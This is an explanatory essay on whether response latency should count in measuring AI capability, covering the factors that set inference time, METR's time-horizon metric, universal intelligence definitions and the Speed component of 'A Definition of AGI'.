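# Whether response latency belongs in the measurement of AI capability

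## What response latency is and what determines it

Response latency is the time between giving a system a request and receiving its usable answer. For current AI systems, the term mostly concerns large language models, which produce text piece by piece, and agents, programs that let a language model call tools such as a web search or a code interpreter over many rounds. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten agent applications and found that single requests took from seconds to several hours. They also note that well-known capability tests, such as SWE-bench for software repair and WebArena for web browsing, measure whether a system completes the task but record little about where the time went.

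Suppose two systems receive the same mathematics problem and return the same correct proof, but System A takes 20 seconds and System B takes a little over seven hours. A test that counts correct answers would score them equally. Whether A is more capable depends partly on what "capable" means and partly on why B took longer. B may have needed a far longer chain of reasoning, or it may have run exactly the same reasoning as A on slower chips, waited in a queue, or spent most of the time waiting for an external program to finish.

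### The parts of the delay

Engineers who run language models split a request into phases. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, distinguish scheduling, prefill and decode. During scheduling, the request waits for a place on the machine. During prefill, the model processes the input's tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) that it reads and writes. It can process them all in parallel because the whole input is available from the start. During decode, the model writes the output one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

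Two measurements follow from this. Time to first token covers the queue and the prefill. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that, and a gap of 10 milliseconds amounts to 100 tokens a second for one user, in the conversion that *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) gives. For agents there is also the time in tools, which Ismayilov (2026), in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing*, counts as the time per call multiplied by the number of calls, summed over all tools. With the queue written out separately, the formula is:

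latency = queueing time + input time + (output tokens × time per output token) + tool time

An agent repeats this cycle many times, and the total latency is the sum of the cycles that have to wait for the one before. Ismayilov assumes that tool calls never overlap, which overstates the delay for some software. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of several agent frameworks, traced concurrent tool calls in AutoGen.

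What counts as "usable" depends on the purpose. Someone can start reading a chat reply at the first token, but half a line of suggested code has little value, and a proof is usable only when it is complete. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) accordingly recommends measuring time to first token for live conversation and time to the complete response for work an agent does in the background.

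Queueing time grows faster than the load on the machine. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals, the average time from arrival to completion equals the processing time divided by one minus the load, so it is twice the processing time when the machine is half busy and ten times at 90 percent. Input time rises steeply with prompt length; Agrawal and colleagues put the computation for a 32,000-token prompt at four times that for a 16,000-token one. Even so, in models for images and text on small devices, an extra output token adds at least ten times as much delay as an extra input token, according to *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026).

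The share of time that tools take is less settled. In five of the ten applications that Chang and colleagues ran, tools and environments took at least as much time as the model. For an agent that does machine-learning research, running the experiments took 90 percent of the time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran two openly available models, Gemma and Qwen, inside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and the model accounted for 71 to 98 percent of the running time. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model's share is 40 to 45 percent, and starting up the agent and its isolated working environment takes another 31 to 48 percent. These studies used different tasks and machines, so the figures need not conflict. Chang and colleagues treat any such measurement as the joint result of a workload and a serving system, and warn that a study that doesn't specify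 the serving system may attribute a delay to the workload when the hardware caused it.

### Number of steps and time per step

For a model working without tools, the largest term in the formula is usually the middle one, the number of output tokens multiplied by the time per token. The number of output tokens depends mainly on the model, including how it was trained, how long it reasons before it answers, and how directly it reaches the solution. The time per token depends mainly on the provider's hardware and serving stack, meaning the chips, software, batching and queueing used to run the model.

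To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so the time per token on a single chip cannot fall much below the size of the model divided by the speed of the memory. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) uses this approximation, with two bytes for each parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters then occupies 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, so it needs roughly 5 milliseconds per token and can produce at most about 200 tokens a second. Doubling the memory speed would double that limit without changing the text the model produces.

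Latency also depends on software. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of one image-recognition network, ResNet-152, on one small Nvidia board under five software frameworks. The fastest framework took 2.3 milliseconds and the slowest took 285, about 125 times as long. Accuracy also varied by up to 4.6 percentage points, so changing the software can also change the answers.

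Latency also depends on batching. Since reading the parameters is the slow part, providers process many users' requests together and use each reading for all of them. *SiFAR* (2026) explains that this increases output per machine but makes each user wait longer. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models the time per token as d + eB + fBx, where B is the number of requests in the batch, x is the length of the text that the model has to take into account, and d, e and f are constants for a given installation. The same request to the same model can therefore take longer when the provider puts more requests in the batch.

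The division between model and machine is useful, but the two overlap. Larger models are slower per token on the same chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a theoretical analysis from the research organisation Epoch, gives the rule of thumb that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. The provider's serving software can also reduce the number of passes through the model needed to generate a given number of tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting each token keeps the probabilities of the final text exactly the same as if the large model had worked alone. Erdil calculates that this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, from 35 to 71 tokens a second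 at a similar cost.

More hardware shortens a delay only where the work can be divided. Serial compute consists of steps that must follow one another, while parallel compute consists of steps that can run at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles together may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, yet only the easy ones finish sooner with more processors. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work is strictly serial, no number of processors can make the whole task more than ten times faster. Writing text involves both kinds of compute. The calculation for a single token can be spread over several chips, up to a point, but the thousandth token has to wait for the 999 before it.

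### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model solves a problem by writing 20,000 tokens, with no tools, no queue and a short input. At 50 tokens a second, the answer takes 400 seconds. On a faster installation that produces 1,000 tokens a second, the same answer takes 20 seconds. At 10 dollars per million tokens, it costs 0.20 dollars either way.

Now suppose the model makes 64 separate attempts at once, using 1.28 million tokens in total and costing $12.80. If the hardware has room for all of them, the wait is hardly longer than for a single attempt, apart from the time needed to pick the best result. The model could instead use the same 1.28 million tokens in one long chain of reasoning. At the same price per token, this also costs $12.80, but at 50 tokens a second it takes 25,600 seconds, or about seven hours and seven minutes.

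| Arrangement | Latency | Tokens written | Tokens per second, all attempts | Cost | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, slow installation | 400 s | 20,000 | 50 | $0.20 | Room for one slow stream |
| One attempt, fast installation | 20 s | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.20 | Much faster chips or more of them |
| 64 attempts side by side, slow installation | About 400 s | 1.28 million | 3,200 | $12.80 | Room for 64 slow streams |
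| One chain 64 times as long, slow installation | 25,600 s | 1.28 million | 50 | $12.80 | Room for one slow stream with a very long text |

Five quantities are easily confused here. Latency is the wait for an answer. Throughput is the whole installation's output per second, to all users. Inference compute is the computation used to answer rather than to train, and for short texts it is about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Cost is the money somebody pays. The hardware requirement is the equipment that must be available at one time. Going from one attempt to 64 raises all of these except latency, while the long chain raises compute, cost and latency but leaves throughput unchanged.

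System B's seven hours could be the long chain in the last row, or the short solution of 20,000 tokens on a machine that generates less than one token a second. Timing B cannot distinguish these cases, even though the first requires 64 times as much reasoning as the second.

The example unrealistically assumes the same price at both speeds. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the fastest possible service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest, because speed requires more chips that each do less useful work. Real installations also show a trade-off between low latency and high throughput. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) sent 2,993 medical requests to one model, WiNGPT-2.7, on two Nvidia A800 chips. With 8 requests running at a time, the set took 1,387 seconds and each request received 31 tokens a second. With 128 at a time, the set took 378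 seconds, but each request received only 7 tokens a second. An answer of average length, about 115 tokens, thus took around 4 seconds with 8 requests running and 17 seconds with 128, while the estimated cost of the set fell from about $0.61 to $0.17.

### Answering time as a setting

Latency was chiefly a matter for engineers until the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write intermediate tokens, often called thinking, before the final answer. The user or developer can often decide whether and how much a model thinks. Yuan and colleagues ran Gemma and Qwen with thinking on and off by changing one setting. When it was on, thinking made up 46 to 68 percent of Gemma's output and 29 to 41 percent of Qwen's.

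The extra tokens can add a lot of time for a small gain in score. On the medical test of Zhuang and colleagues, the reasoning model WiNGPT-3.0 wrote about 3.4 million tokens and scored 69.6, while WiNGPT-2.7, which is the same size, wrote 345,000 and scored 65.5. Under the same load, WiNGPT-3.0 took 7,917 seconds and WiNGPT-2.7 took 830. But thinking can also reduce the total work. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma needed an average of 18 rounds of tool use with thinking on and 109 with it off, largely because without thinking it kept repeating file edits that failed.

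Agents widen the range further, because an agent can keep calling the model and its tools until someone stops it. The person who sets up a test therefore chooses how long the system works. If the score depends on that choice, a plot of score against the compute allowed (an inference scaling curve) describes the system better than a single number. Whether the time itself belongs in the description is a separate question. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues list latency, cost and task completion under "agent behavior", which covers what a user perceives from outside, and keep "agent capabilities" for skills such as planning and tool use. Latency could be classified in other ways, and most of the options fall under three positions.

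On the solvability view, capability is what a system can solve, however long it takes, so Systems A and B are equal on this problem. On the speed view, speed is part of capability, and A is more capable because it reached the same proof in a fraction of the time. On the budget view, capability can only be judged relative to a stated limit on time, money or compute, so A is more capable if the limit is one hour, but the two are equal if it is a day.

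## The view that capability is what a system can solve, however slowly

A proof that took a week to find is no less correct than one that took a minute. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, and nobody treats the delay as a sign of modest ability. Other mathematicians would compare him with the many people who could not have proved the theorem in any length of time. The solvability view applies the same standard to machines, and ranks both System A and System B above a system that could never produce the proof.

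People would also wait for an answer that is valuable enough. In *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown asks what inference cost people would pay for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, or for new life-saving drugs (Brown, 2026). He also lists how long OpenAI's systems have worked on a problem: seconds for o1, minutes for o3, hours for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for current agents. Someone who insisted on an answer within a minute would have missed most of what the later systems could do.

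Brown gives an example in *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a No Priors podcast interview. An unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Other people then obtained the disproof from GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, by asking it to list possible strategies and steering it towards a promising one. Brown guesses that an automatic procedure for trying every strategy would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000. On the solvability view, GPT-5.5 had this capability from the day of its release, before anyone used it to find the disproof. The example is weakened by the fact that the people steering the model knew a disproof existed, and by the roughness of Brown's estimate.

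In practice, more time does not make every problem solvable, so this view can still distinguish between systems. Brown says on the podcast that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, could do little more with $10 million of computation than with $10. He told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that two years of thought would not help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. Newer models also have limits that extra time has not removed. One made Brown's poker algorithms far faster, but even with a lot of time it did not invent a better algorithm than the published ones.

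Tests with large token budgets support the distinction between a model that is slow and one that can't solve a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets mostly ten to a thousand times the usual size. At the large budgets, newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare a low-budget test to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. A model that fails such a test may only have run out of tokens.

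Brown does not go as far as the solvability view. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the summary of a 2026 conference talk, he recommends replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute, which is closer to the budget view.

### A measure with no limit on computation

The most explicit formal version of the solvability view is older than language models. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's score is a weighted sum over environments:

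Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

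This formula measures time in turns. Since the environment waits for each action, an agent that took a year to choose each one would receive the same score as an agent that chose the same actions instantly. The score does depend on how many turns the agent needs to learn. One of Legg and Hutter's sample environments gives a reward of 2^(−k) on turn k whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that starts alternating only on the sixth turn can collect at most 1/32 of the total reward, however fast its processor is.

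Legg and Hutter reject definitions of intelligence that include efficiency, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which mentions the optimal use of limited resources "including time". They call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent is already subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also say that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Efficiency matters to them as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation.

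The rat example is persuasive, but the "superfluous" half of the argument has a gap. Legg and Hutter treat an agent as a function that takes the history so far and returns the next action. A reasoning model with an adjustable token budget does not correspond to any single function of this kind. With 1,000 tokens it may choose one action and with a million tokens another, so it is in effect two agents with two scores. The fact that all real resources are finite doesn't determine which of the two an evaluator should score. Someone has to set the limit, or else decide to score the model at whatever setting it does best, which is what the solvability view recommends. (Work on bounded optimality, which belongs with the budget view, starts from the limit instead.)

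AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future before each action, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Nobody can build it because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and Legg and Hutter say that calculating expected rewards would be infeasible even if it were. They accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They point out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

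A practical test needs a replacement for Kolmogorov complexity (K). Legg and Hutter suggest measures that also count a program's running time, such as Levin's Kt complexity. The time needed to compute an environment would then affect its weight, but the time the agent spends choosing its actions would still not count. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the step from the definition to a practical test "not straightforward".

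### Task difficulty in human time

Evaluators of current models have found a more practical way to leave out the model's speed. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take people instead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

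METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how it measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon is not a sharp boundary between what a model can and cannot solve. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

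A two-hour horizon means that a model can replace two hours of serial human labour with a 50 percent success rate, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the measure's limitations. Many readers wrongly take it to mean that the model works for two hours. According to METR, models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve, but it does not publish the models' times because they vary greatly with the inference provider and the agent's setup.

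Human time thus serves as a unit of difficulty. For long tasks, METR wants work whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new bugs. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

Human time has weaknesses as a unit of difficulty. If METR had hired faster programmers, every horizon would be shorter even though the models were the same. According to the January note, different conventions for the human times could change the results by a factor of more than 1.25. Human time also does not measure difficulty consistently across different kinds of work. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly.

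METR's practice also departs from the pure solvability view, because every run has a token limit and a time limit. For the original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues set the token limits high enough that raising them further would have made little difference to the success rate. That is harder with newer models. In a July note on capability metrics, METR (2026) quotes an evaluation by the AI Security Institute that capped runs at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon.

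### The hardware argument

METR's reason for not publishing the models' times is close to a general argument for leaving latency out of capability. In its first form, the argument concerns what belongs to a model:

1. If a quantity changes while the model stays the same, it is not a property of the model.
2. Moving a model to a faster chip changes its response latency while the model stays the same.
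3. Response latency is therefore not a property of the model.
4. Capability is a property of the model.
5. Response latency is therefore no part of capability.

The argument works for the time per step. It would be strange to say that the faster installation in the earlier worked example made the model more capable. But the model wrote 20,000 tokens on both installations, and another model that needs 1.28 million tokens for the same problem needs that many on any chip. The number of steps passes the test in the first premise, so someone who thinks that slowness counts against a model can restate the complaint in steps instead of seconds.

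The first premise is also too strict. The ResNet-152 measurements showed that a change of software can alter a model's accuracy as well as its speed, so accuracy would not be a property of the model either under this premise. A defender of the solvability view cannot accept that. The obvious fix is to specify the software framework when reporting accuracy. The same fix works for latency, since a model's latency on a stated machine under a stated load does not change when somebody buys a different machine.

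Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what is being assessed. A hospital that rents an AI service is assessing the whole service, including the chips, so changing the chips changes what it is assessing. The argument applies much better to a model whose developer publishes the parameters, because users can then run it on hardware they choose.

The second form of the argument is about the future:

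1. Systems that are slow today will soon be fast.
2. A judgement about capability should not expire when the technology improves.
3. A judgement about capability should therefore not rest on slowness.

The first premise is an empirical claim with some support. Brown suggests in his slides that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, and he says on the No Priors podcast that the cost of a result like the Erdős disproof probably falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model. But these figures concern price, and a lower price does not always mean a shorter wait. Brown also warns in the slides that latency eventually becomes a bottleneck for a serial chain of thought, and that parallel attempts use compute less efficiently.

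Brown's figures also compare one model with its successors. Suppose GPT-5.5 needs $100,000 to find a disproof and a later model needs $1,000. GPT-5.5 would still be slow and expensive on this problem. Showing otherwise would require evidence that GPT-5.5 itself had become much faster.

Whether the second premise is reasonable depends on the decision. A company choosing a system to use this year has no reason to ignore current delays, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters has good reason to look beyond them, because other people will be able to run the model on chips made later.

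### Exhaustive search and the lookup table

The main objection to the solvability view is that, with unlimited time, almost any system can solve almost any problem whose answer can be checked. Brown's standard example of a task that rewards patience is Sudoku. A system that fills the blanks with random numbers, checks the result against the rules, and starts again if it breaks them will eventually solve every puzzle.

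If capability is what a system can solve, however slowly, then a program that tries every possible way to fill in a Sudoku grid is as capable at Sudoku as an ordinary solving program. A puzzle with 50 blanks has 9^50 possible fillings, or about 5 × 10^47. At a trillion guesses a second, the first program would take roughly 10^28 years to try them all, while the ordinary solving program finishes in a fraction of a second.

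The same reasoning covers much of mathematics. A computer can mechanically check a proof written in a formal language, so a short program could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one. If the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof in that language, the program will eventually print it. In that literal sense the program can solve the problem, but nobody would pay to run it because it would take far too long. People who say they would wait for a proof or a cure evidently have some limit in mind, perhaps years or decades.

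Language models can search in this way too. A model usually picks each token at random, with every token having at least a tiny chance. Any finite text therefore has some probability p of appearing, and takes 1/p attempts on average. With a reliable checker and unlimited attempts, GPT-3 would solve every problem that its best successor can solve, provided the answer fits in the space the model can write. Brown's remark that GPT-3 could do little with $10 million is true because that budget limits the number of attempts.

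Some real systems already solve more problems when given more attempts. METR's July note quotes Kapoor and colleagues, who write that the accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from close to zero on a first attempt to over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and over 30 percent with a million. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, examines similar results from repeated sampling and finds that, between scores of about 20 and 80 percent, the cost grew roughly exponentially with the score.

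The objection holds where answers are easy to check, which includes much of the mathematics and programming on which developers test their models. Where checking is hard, "can solve" still separates one system from another. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Bhutan by listing names cannot recognise the right one, and a new drug must be tested in patients however much computing is available. METR also quotes Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that without an automatic checker, the usual methods for picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred samples.

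Faster hardware helps an exhaustive search very little. If a problem of size n requires 2^n steps, a chip a thousand times faster raises the largest n solvable in a given time by only about ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. The table shows the largest problem a machine could finish in one day.

| Steps required | Largest n at a billion steps a second | Largest n at a trillion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
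| n² | 9.3 million | 294 million |
| n³ | 44,000 | 442,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 56 |

For n = 100, the slower machine would need about 40 trillion years and the faster one about 40 billion, which is still almost three times the age of the universe. The second form of the hardware argument therefore fails for problems like this, regardless of chip prices.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a related objection in 1981. As Legg and Hutter recount it, a machine that looks up prepared answers in an enormous table could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, without having anything that people would call intelligence. Such a table could not exist in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

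Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how efficient an agent is. By their definition, an agent is intelligent if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. This position is consistent, and they are right that such a machine would be extraordinarily useful if it existed. But their definition commits them to giving a high score to any program that works through all the possibilities, even one that would take billions of years to choose its first action.

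Block's machine is also a problem for attempts to exclude brute force by limiting response time, because looking up an answer is quick in principle. The waste lies in the size of the table and the work of filling it. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's proposal to require a compressed representation of the subject matter as well as good answers, which amounts to a limit on memory.

### Requiring feasible growth

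A defender of the solvability view can exclude both exhaustive search and the giant table without setting a time limit in seconds. Computer scientists usually call a method feasible if the resources it needs grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, as 2^n does. The defender can say that a system is capable of a kind of task if it can solve instances of increasing size with both time and memory growing polynomially. The random Sudoku guesser fails this condition, and so does Block's table, which multiplies in size with every additional word of conversation.

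This condition is consistent with the first form of the hardware argument. A chip that is a thousand times faster divides the running time by a thousand but doesn't change how that time grows with the size of the problem. Ordinary computers of different designs can also simulate one another with only polynomial overhead, so a method that is feasible on one is feasible on the others. Quantum computers may be an exception for some problems.

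The growth condition restricts the solver but not the choice of problems, so an agent that found a feasible method for a harder class of problems would receive full credit. It therefore avoids Legg and Hutter's objection to a similar idea. W. D. Smith had proposed an intelligence test made up only of problems in the class P, which are yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Legg and Hutter object that if a breakthrough let agents solve problems believed to lie outside P, those agents would surely be more intelligent, but Smith's test would not measure the difference.

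The condition has other weaknesses. Growth is a property of a family of problems, so it is undefined for a single problem such as the Riemann Hypothesis, or for a test with a fixed list of questions, which a finite table of answers is enough to pass. The boundary between polynomial and exponential can also mislead at realistic sizes. For n = 1,000, a polynomial method that takes n^10 steps needs 10^30 of them, while an exponential method that takes 1.01^n steps needs only about 21,000. Programs that solve logical puzzles in industry often take exponential time in the worst case but work well on the cases engineers meet.

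The view therefore holds in a narrower form. A correct answer is worth no less because it took a long time, and the time per step depends more on the machine than on the model. But the number of steps is not just a matter of hardware, and "however slowly" has to mean within some feasible range. For families of problems, the growth condition sets that range without measuring time. For single problems and fixed tests, somebody has to choose a limit, and whether a system counts as capable will depend on that choice.

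The view is also still useful for interpreting test results. A success at any budget shows that the system can solve the task, but a failure at a small budget shows very little. In its July note, METR describes the usual way around this, raising the budget until the score levels off, and points out that the resulting number is not well defined if the score never does. According to Brown, current models with reasonable supporting software can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. An evaluator who stops after a day therefore knows only that the model did not solve the task in that time, not that it cannot solve it.

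## The view that speed is part of intelligence

The speed view takes an idea from psychological research on humans, that how quickly a mind works is part of how good it is, and applies it to machines. Francis Galton timed people's reactions on a large scale in the late nineteenth century, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how closely quick reactions are related to intelligence.

### Speed in human intelligence tests

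Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests, includes several kinds of speed. Researchers built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three levels. General intelligence, or g, is at the top and reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. The second level contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory, and the third contains more than 80 narrow abilities. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, reprinted in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), includes cognitive processing speed, decision speed or reaction time, and psychomotor speed (the speed of movement).

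Processing speed and decision speed may be the same ability. Psychologists usually measure processing speed by counting how many items a person completes within a time limit, and decision speed by timing each response on a computer. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* cites evidence that the two differ mainly because they are measured differently.

Psychologists also distinguish speed tests from power tests. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* gives the classical definition of a speed test as one with tasks so simple that anyone could solve them with enough time. In a test that involves crossing out every letter "a" on a page, for example, people differ only in how long they take. A power test uses problems of increasing difficulty and allows enough time to attempt them all, so the result depends on how hard a problem each person can solve. Systems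 A and B would tie on a power test because their proofs are identical.

### What the correlation with general ability shows

People who are quick on simple tasks also tend to do better on difficult ones. A review of 50 years of research, cited in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, found a correlation with g of −0.22 for simple reaction time, where there is only one signal, and −0.4 where the person has to choose among eight responses. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tend to take less time. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in g that reaction time statistically accounts for, which is about 5 percent and 16 percent, so many slow people must still score well.

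Some of the correlation may come from the design of the tests. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test* notes that many studies measure reasoning under a time limit. Someone who works quickly reaches more questions, so a timed reasoning test also partly measures speed.

Psychologists also disagree about what causes the correlation. One theory is that speed is the basis of g. *Binet’s Error* describes the reasoning. Reaction-time tasks are so easy that everyone gets them right, presumably by the same mental procedure, so people differ like computers running the same program on faster or slower processors. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* summarises a version of this theory held by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, in which encoding and retrieving information faster improves performance on more demanding tasks. This may be because people have to keep rehearsing what they hold in working memory while they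 work on it, and both take time.

Other psychologists think that working memory itself, or the control of attention, is the basis of g. A person who concentrates well would then both reason better and respond faster. Reaction times also depend on how fast people can move, which *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing* gives as a reason to measure inspection time instead. In that test, the researcher briefly shows two lines of clearly different lengths and asks which is longer, and the person need not answer quickly. Scores on this test are also related to intelligence, so the correlation between speed and intelligence is not due only to how fast people move.

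Speed and intelligence may also share a biological cause. If some people's nerve cells transmit signals more efficiently, those people might be both faster and better at reasoning, even if the speed itself contributed little to the reasoning. Speed would then be a useful sign of intelligence in people, but there would be no reason to expect the same in machines. A faster chip does not improve a model's training, and more capable language models are often slower because they tend to be larger.

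### The Speed score in *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, made speed a formal requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI). McGrew is one of the 33 authors. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and in its proficiency at them. To measure this, they adapt CHC theory into ten components worth 10 percent each:

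- General Knowledge
- Reading and Writing
- Mathematical Ability
- On-the-Spot Reasoning
- Working Memory
- Long-Term Memory Storage
- Long-Term Memory Retrieval
- Visual Processing
- Auditory Processing
- Speed

A score of 100 percent means AGI, so a system that got full marks for everything else but was slower than people at simple tasks would score 90 percent and not count as AGI.

Speed consists of ten subtests worth 1 percent each. The evaluator measures the AI's time or rate of work and awards the point if the AI is at least as fast as the average for well-educated adults. Unnecessary thinking on a simple task counts towards the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring reading speed by the time to first token on a 100,000-token prompt, and writing speed by the rate of token output. Engineers use the same two quantities to measure the performance of a serving stack.

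| Subtest | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual speed: search | Find every "a" and "t" in a passage | 0% | 0% |
| Perceptual speed: compare | Find the names that differ between two lists | 0% | 0% |
| Reading speed | Read a passage for 60 seconds and answer a question about it | 1% | 1% |
| Writing speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1% | 1% |
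| Number facility | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 | 1% | 1% |
| Simple reaction time | Respond whenever a blue flash appears in a video | 0% | 0% |
| Choice reaction time | Answer L or R according to the direction of an arrow | 0% | 0% |
| Inspection time | Pick the image that contains a bell | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison speed | Say which of two words comes first alphabetically | 0% | 0% |
| Pointer fluency | Close browser tabs one by one with a mouse | 0% | 0% |

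GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3 percent for speed, although their total scores were 27 and 57 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that several of the speed subtests require images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process and GPT-5 processes slowly, and that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. The On-the-Spot Reasoning score rose from zero for GPT-4 to 7 percent for GPT-5, so a large improvement in reasoning came with no improvement in measured speed. Two models are weak evidence about machines in general, and the project's website has no scores for later models.

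Time affects other components too. In Long-Term Memory Retrieval, 6 percent of the AGI score is for fluency, or producing many ideas or words quickly. Typical tasks include listing uses for a pencil or words that rhyme with "tone", usually in 60 seconds. The subtest for naming objects also includes the Stroop task, in which the name of one colour appears in ink of another. This conflict must delay the answer by less than 90 milliseconds. In Auditory Processing, 1 percent is for conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. Including the Speed component, at least 17 percent of the AGI score depends on answering in time.

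But most of this concerns simple tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues define Mathematical Ability and On-the-Spot Reasoning without mentioning speed, so Systems A and B could both get credit for the proof. Their framework combines the two views by requiring speed on tasks that everyone can do and mostly following the solvability view on difficult ones.

### The same model on a faster chip

If a provider moved GPT-5 to a chip ten times faster and changed nothing else, the model would gain nothing on reading, writing and arithmetic, because it already has those points and gets no extra credit for exceeding the human average. It could gain up to seven points on the other subtests, depending on why it failed them.

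Suppose a person needs one second to pick the image that contains a bell, and the model needs six. If all six seconds are computation, a chip ten times faster reduces them to 0.6 and the model passes. If two seconds are spent sending the images over a network, the total falls only to 2.4 seconds and the model still fails. If the model picks the wrong image, a faster chip doesn't help. This could happen, since GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning and on scanning complicated pictures.

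Some reaction tests also depend on how the system takes in information. In one, the examiner reads out letters and the AI has to say "beep" whenever it hears a Q. A system that starts processing the recording only after it ends would fail, however fast its chip.

Outside the Speed component, GPT-5 lacked two of the six points for fluency and one of the three for voice, probably the one for conversation. In the best case, the faster chip would therefore add ten points in total and raise the score from 57 to 67 percent. A model would gain the same amount by going from no long-term memory storage to complete mastery of it.

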